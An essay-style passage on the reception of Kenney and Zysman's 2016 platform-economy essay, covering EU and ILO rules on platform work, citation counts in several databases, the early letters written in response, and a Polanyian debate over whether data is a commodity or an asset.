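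A country that missed the deadline may still have strict rules. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

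All this supports Kenney and Zysman's view that the technology does not determine whether a rider is an employee. But the right legal status may not be enough to protect the rider. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ food delivery workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher agree in *Employees without Employers* (2026), because German food delivery relies on subcontractors. A rider there can be an employee and still have no employment contract with the platform that organizes the work.

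A worldwide standard is further away. On June 12, 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to classify workers correctly, based mainly on the facts of their work and pay. Unlike the EU directive, it does not presume that they are employees. Employees must receive at least any applicable minimum wage, but governments only have to consider extending this to the self-employed. Social security also depends on a worker's status, unlike in the Danish idea, where benefits come with citizenship.

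The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. It takes effect a year after two have done so, in June 2027 at the earliest. It covers only services that people perform at someone's request. That seems to leave out most consignment work, because app developers and YouTube producers usually finish the product before any customer asks for it.

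## How widely the essay has been cited, and for what

Scholars who write about the platform economy cite Kenney and Zysman's essay very often. *A Review of Policy Documents on Platform Economy* (2023) ranks the essay first in a table of the ten most-cited journal articles on the subject. The table does not give citation counts, a database or search terms, so the size of the essay's lead is unclear. The essay is also the oldest article in the table, so it had more time to collect citations.

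The other nine articles are about platform work or the sharing economy. They include a study of Uber's drivers and one of food couriers in Italy and Britain, but none on app stores or cloud computing. Kenney and Zysman had rejected "sharing" and "gig" as names for the subject, but this ranking places their essay among papers on those topics.

### Why the counts differ

The essay can have no more citations than either Kenney or Zysman has in total. The website Rankless, in its 2026 profile *Martín Kenney*, lists 16,900 citations for Kenney, using data from OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. Of these, 9,100 are "indexed", meaning they come from papers that have themselves been cited.

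Rankless lists 3,500 indexed citations across 102 papers by Zysman. Because Zysman co-wrote the essay, it can have at most 3,500 citations on this measure. An earlier copy of the profile listed 2,800 citations across 93 papers, so this limit depends on the date of the profile.

The essay could have fewer than 1,000 indexed citations or more than 3,000. For comparison, Rankless lists about 1,000 for *Platform Revolution*, a guide to the platform business by Parker, Van Alstyne and Choudary that came out in the same year.

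Google Scholar usually gives higher citation counts than Scopus or Web of Science because it also includes theses, working papers and reports on the open web, while the other two cover a selected list of journals, books and conference papers. This probably matters more for an essay in a policy magazine than for a paper in a specialist journal, since its likely readers include think tanks and government bodies. The essay seems to rank high among Kenney's works on Google Scholar. His university page, UC Davis' *Martin Kenney*, lists it first of five works, ahead of two books published more than twenty years before it. The five are not ordered by date or title, and the page may have copied Google Scholar's default order, which is by citations.

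Mistakes in references can lower a citation count too. The library catalogue Labourline gives the magazine's name as "Science and Technology" instead of "Issues in Science and Technology". If a citing author copies an error like this, a database may fail to match the reference to the essay, or may split the essay into two records.

Citation counts are much lower in Web of Science. Lay-Raby, Espinosa-Cristia and Contreras-Barraza (2025), in *Beyond Post-Fordism*, searched the database for English-language articles with "platform economy" in the title, abstract or keywords and found 1,573. In this set, Kenney's papers had 313 citations and Zysman's had 256, compared with 1,480 for Mark Graham and 1,286 for Juliet Schor, who both study platform work. If the essay is in the set, it has at most 256 citations there.

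That is hard to reconcile with the essay's first place in the 2023 table, where a paper Graham co-wrote came second. The set may leave the essay out, since the search excluded editorials and letters, and a database might not class a magazine essay as a research article. Lay-Raby and colleagues still call Kenney and Zysman "foundational" and say that later authors build on them. But they date the early theoretical work in their network to about 2020 on average, so this judgment may be based more on Kenney and Zysman's later papers than on the essay.

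### A field that grew after 2016

The essay appeared just before research on platforms began to grow rapidly. *Tracing the development of platform economy research* (2026), which also uses Web of Science, counts 254 publications in 2016, 408 in 2017 and 1,504 in 2024. If the same share of new papers had cited the essay every year, it would have received about six times as many citations in 2024 as in 2016 without becoming any more influential. A high citation total therefore partly reflects timing. Uber and Airbnb were already in dispute with city governments when the essay came out, so the growth in research does not show that the essay started the field.

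The measured size of the field depends heavily on the search. For 2005 to 2024, the yearly figures add up to about 10,200 publications, more than six times the number that Lay-Raby and colleagues found in the same database for the same years. They included only papers that used the exact phrase "platform economy", which excludes many papers on gig work or the sharing economy. Kenney and Zysman's essay looks more central in the smaller set than it would in the larger one, because the papers in the smaller set all use the essay's own term.

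### Which disciplines use it

Management scholars who study platforms seem to rely on other works. Schüler and Petrik (2022), in *Objectives of platform research*, mapped 10,357 papers in management, business and economics that used the word "platform". Their method, co-citation analysis, treats two works as related if later papers often cite both. They divide the number of papers that cite both by the square root of the product of the two works' separate citation totals. If 100 papers cite one work, 400 cite another and 20 cite both, the strength of the link is 20/√(100 × 400), or 0.1. This prevents a widely cited work from appearing closely related to everything.

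The result was 14 clusters of related works. Schüler and Petrik examined one in detail, a group of 107 works on platform ecosystems, and name *Platform Revolution* among the most-cited works on platform strategy. They do not cite Kenney and Zysman's essay. Both works came out in 2016, so age cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that people who study how to build and run a platform want advice on pricing, openness and outside developers, and the essay offers little.

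This is only partial evidence about management research, and even weaker evidence about other fields. Schüler and Petrik chose the ecosystem cluster because it contained the main papers of Annabelle Gawer, whose concept of a platform they had adopted. They also found clusters on gig work and the sharing economy, where the essay would fit better. Their data end in 2019, before most of the growth in platform research.

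The disciplines overlap. Lay-Raby and colleagues found two main groups of journals, one on the sociology of work and the other on business and sustainability, with many citations between them. *Platform Revolution* is a business book, but papers in sociology and political science account for 313 of its citations on Rankless.

### What authors cite it for

A citation counts the same whether an author cites a work to agree with it, to attack it or just to show familiarity with the subject. Four works by other authors illustrate this range, but they are far too few to show how common each use is.

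Lay-Raby and colleagues cite the essay in passing, together with Srnicek's book, for the claim that "platform capitalism" deepens and transforms the flexible ways of organizing work that followed mass production. Kenney and Zysman did write about looser ties between workers and employers, but "platform capitalism" is Srnicek's term. Lay-Raby and colleagues use the citation to support a general statement about the literature and don't describe what the essay argued.

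The political scientists Tan and Thelen come closer to borrowing a definition. They cite the essay, among other works, to describe the older platform model, which they contrast with the cloud business.

Grabher and König (2020), in *Disruption, Embedded. A Polanyian Framing of the Platform Economy*, adopt the term "platform economy" and cite the essay for it, but they don't adopt the essay's definition of a platform or its typology. They define a platform as a programmable infrastructure whose operator is never neutral and "curates" its users' dealings. They group platforms by what people trade, such as goods, rides, rooms and labor, much as Kenney and Zysman did, but cite Evans and Gawer and other authors for this grouping.

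The 2023 discussion *Platform Capitalism* engages with the essay more directly. It disputes that the essay's authors were neutral about digital technology, but it does not challenge their account of work and value. In these four cases, the essay's name for its subject has been used more widely than its five types.

In a 2019 working paper, Bearson, Kenney and Zysman also cite the essay for the statement that the platform economy is central to the digital revolution. Authors who continue a line of research normally cite their own earlier work, but such citations add to the total without showing that anyone else found the essay useful.

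### The first responses

Some of the essay's earliest readers responded to its argument more fully than many later papers did. In its summer 2016 issue, Issues in Science and Technology printed letters from academics at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, Stanford and Aalto University in Finland. All three broadly agreed with Kenney and Zysman and wrote mostly about what should come next. The only sharp critic in that issue was at the Center for Global Enterprise.

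The Sant'Anna professor liked that Kenney and Zysman did not treat technology as destiny, and drew a consequence they had not spelled out, that if countries and firms have a choice, they need not all try to lead. A firm can occupy a niche on someone else's platform, and a country can follow others in adopting a technology or deliberately hold it back. The professor's letter also raised the question of how policy could protect what users contribute to a platform.

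The Stanford lecturer was more worried about evidence, writing that few subjects aroused "more passion with fewer facts" than the gig economy. Government data on platform employment were poor and out of date, and the best available came from a research institute of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The lecturer proposed portable benefits, which workers would keep when they changed employers, and called for better statistics and close studies of the workers themselves. Researchers have since provided some of the data, for instance from the tax records that Garin and colleagues used.

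In the letter from Aalto, the professor discussed the funding of the Nordic welfare states that Kenney and Zysman admired. The professor agreed that the security these states offered had made economic reform easier, but pointed out that their tax revenues depended on conventional employment, which platforms might weaken. Finns had discussed higher taxes on environmentally harmful consumption and a permanent payment to everyone with no duty to work. The professor thought no proposal so far offered a lasting solution.

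A vice president of the Kauffman Foundation, an American charity that supports research on entrepreneurship, wrote a fifth letter, which the magazine printed that fall as *Politics of the Platform Economy*. The vice president argued that the effects of platforms depend on political decisions, including where governments set the limits of competition policy. The letter also cited research in several countries which found that stronger social protection, such as unemployment insurance and health care, can raise the number and quality of new businesses. This finding supports the essay's suggestion that people take more risks when they have something to fall back on.

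The foundation later supported Kenney and Zysman's research on platforms, so the letter is weaker evidence of the essay's reception than praise from someone with no such connection. The 2019 working paper acknowledges that support. *What Polanyi Teaches Us about the Platform Economy and Structural Change* (Kenney, Zysman and Bearson, 2021) also acknowledges funding from the foundation, along with support from the German labor ministry. Neither acknowledgment concerns the 2016 essay or shows that funding influenced the letter.

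### Is data a commodity like land and labor?

The most sustained exchange began in the Italian journal *Sociologica*. Kenney and Zysman's essay had treated data as the raw material of platforms, and an article by Grabher and König asked what kind of material it was. The journal later published replies from four groups of scholars, including Kenney, Zysman and Bearson.

Grabher and König took their answer from Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), a history of how market society arose in England. Polanyi called land, labor and money "fictitious commodities" because people buy and sell them although nobody produced them for sale. Labor, for example, is a human activity and cannot be separated from the rest of a person's life. Expensive factory machines had to run continuously, so their owners needed a steady supply of workers, which required a labor market. They argued that platforms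 need data in the same way. Someone who opens Google Maps wants directions and doesn't intend to produce data, but the platform collects the data and earns money from it.

Kenney and colleagues found the idea attractive but raised two objections. First, a by-product is not automatically a fictitious commodity. Winemakers threw away grape skins until someone discovered how to make grappa from them, and the skins became an ordinary commodity. Firms likewise collect, classify and process data to sell something. Second, each of Polanyi's three commodities was tied to a social class: landlords, workers and capitalists. Data has no such class, because many kinds of firms sell it, from credit scores to sports statistics.

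The grappa example is effective because it shows that "not produced for sale" is too broad a test, as it would classify much useful waste as fictitious commodities. The argument about class is weaker, and Kenney and colleagues partly undermined it themselves. They noted that platform firms now hold far more data than the state, which used to hold the most, and that these firms make rules for everyone who uses them. They wrote that this perhaps made platform firms a new kind of organization and justified the label after all. They left the larger question of whether data would bring about another great transformation "for the future to decide".

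Grabher (2021), in *Enclosure 4.0*, gave up the "simple formula" that data is a fictitious commodity, though mainly for a different reason. Polanyi had warned that leaving land and people entirely to the market would destroy them. Data does not wear out, because one firm can use it without depriving another and a copy costs almost nothing. This is true of the data itself, but an unrestricted market in data might still harm the people it describes.

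Grabher proposed calling data an asset instead of a commodity. A commodity is worth what a buyer will pay for it today, while an asset's value comes from the income it will bring in later. At a discount rate of 10 percent, for example, a customer database that will earn $100 at the end of each of the next three years is worth about $249 now. Data brokers such as Acxiom and Experian work on this principle, combining records from many sources and using them repeatedly to make consumer profiles or credit scores. Grabher offered the brokers as a partial answer to the objection that data has no social group behind it, but they are an industry and hardly a class in the sense that landlords were. "Asset" fits platforms better than "commodity" does, since a firm like Facebook earns more by keeping its data and selling advertising than it would by selling the data once.

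The exchange also touched on the essay's claim that political choices decide who benefits. Polanyi had argued that the spread of markets provokes a "double movement", in which society tries to protect itself. Kenney and colleagues thought that debates over rules for platforms, such as whether Uber drivers were employees, were part of such a reaction. Grabher replied that in November 2020, 58 percent of California voters backed a measure that let Uber and Lyft go on treating drivers as contractors. The two firms and the delivery company DoorDash had spent $200 million on the campaign. Grabher suggested that many people accept platforms because they benefit as customers, earn extra income as hosts or drivers, or both. The EU directive of 2024 and the ILO treaty of 2026 have since moved toward protecting platform workers, which suggests that the reaction Polanyi described depends a good deal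 on who makes the decision.
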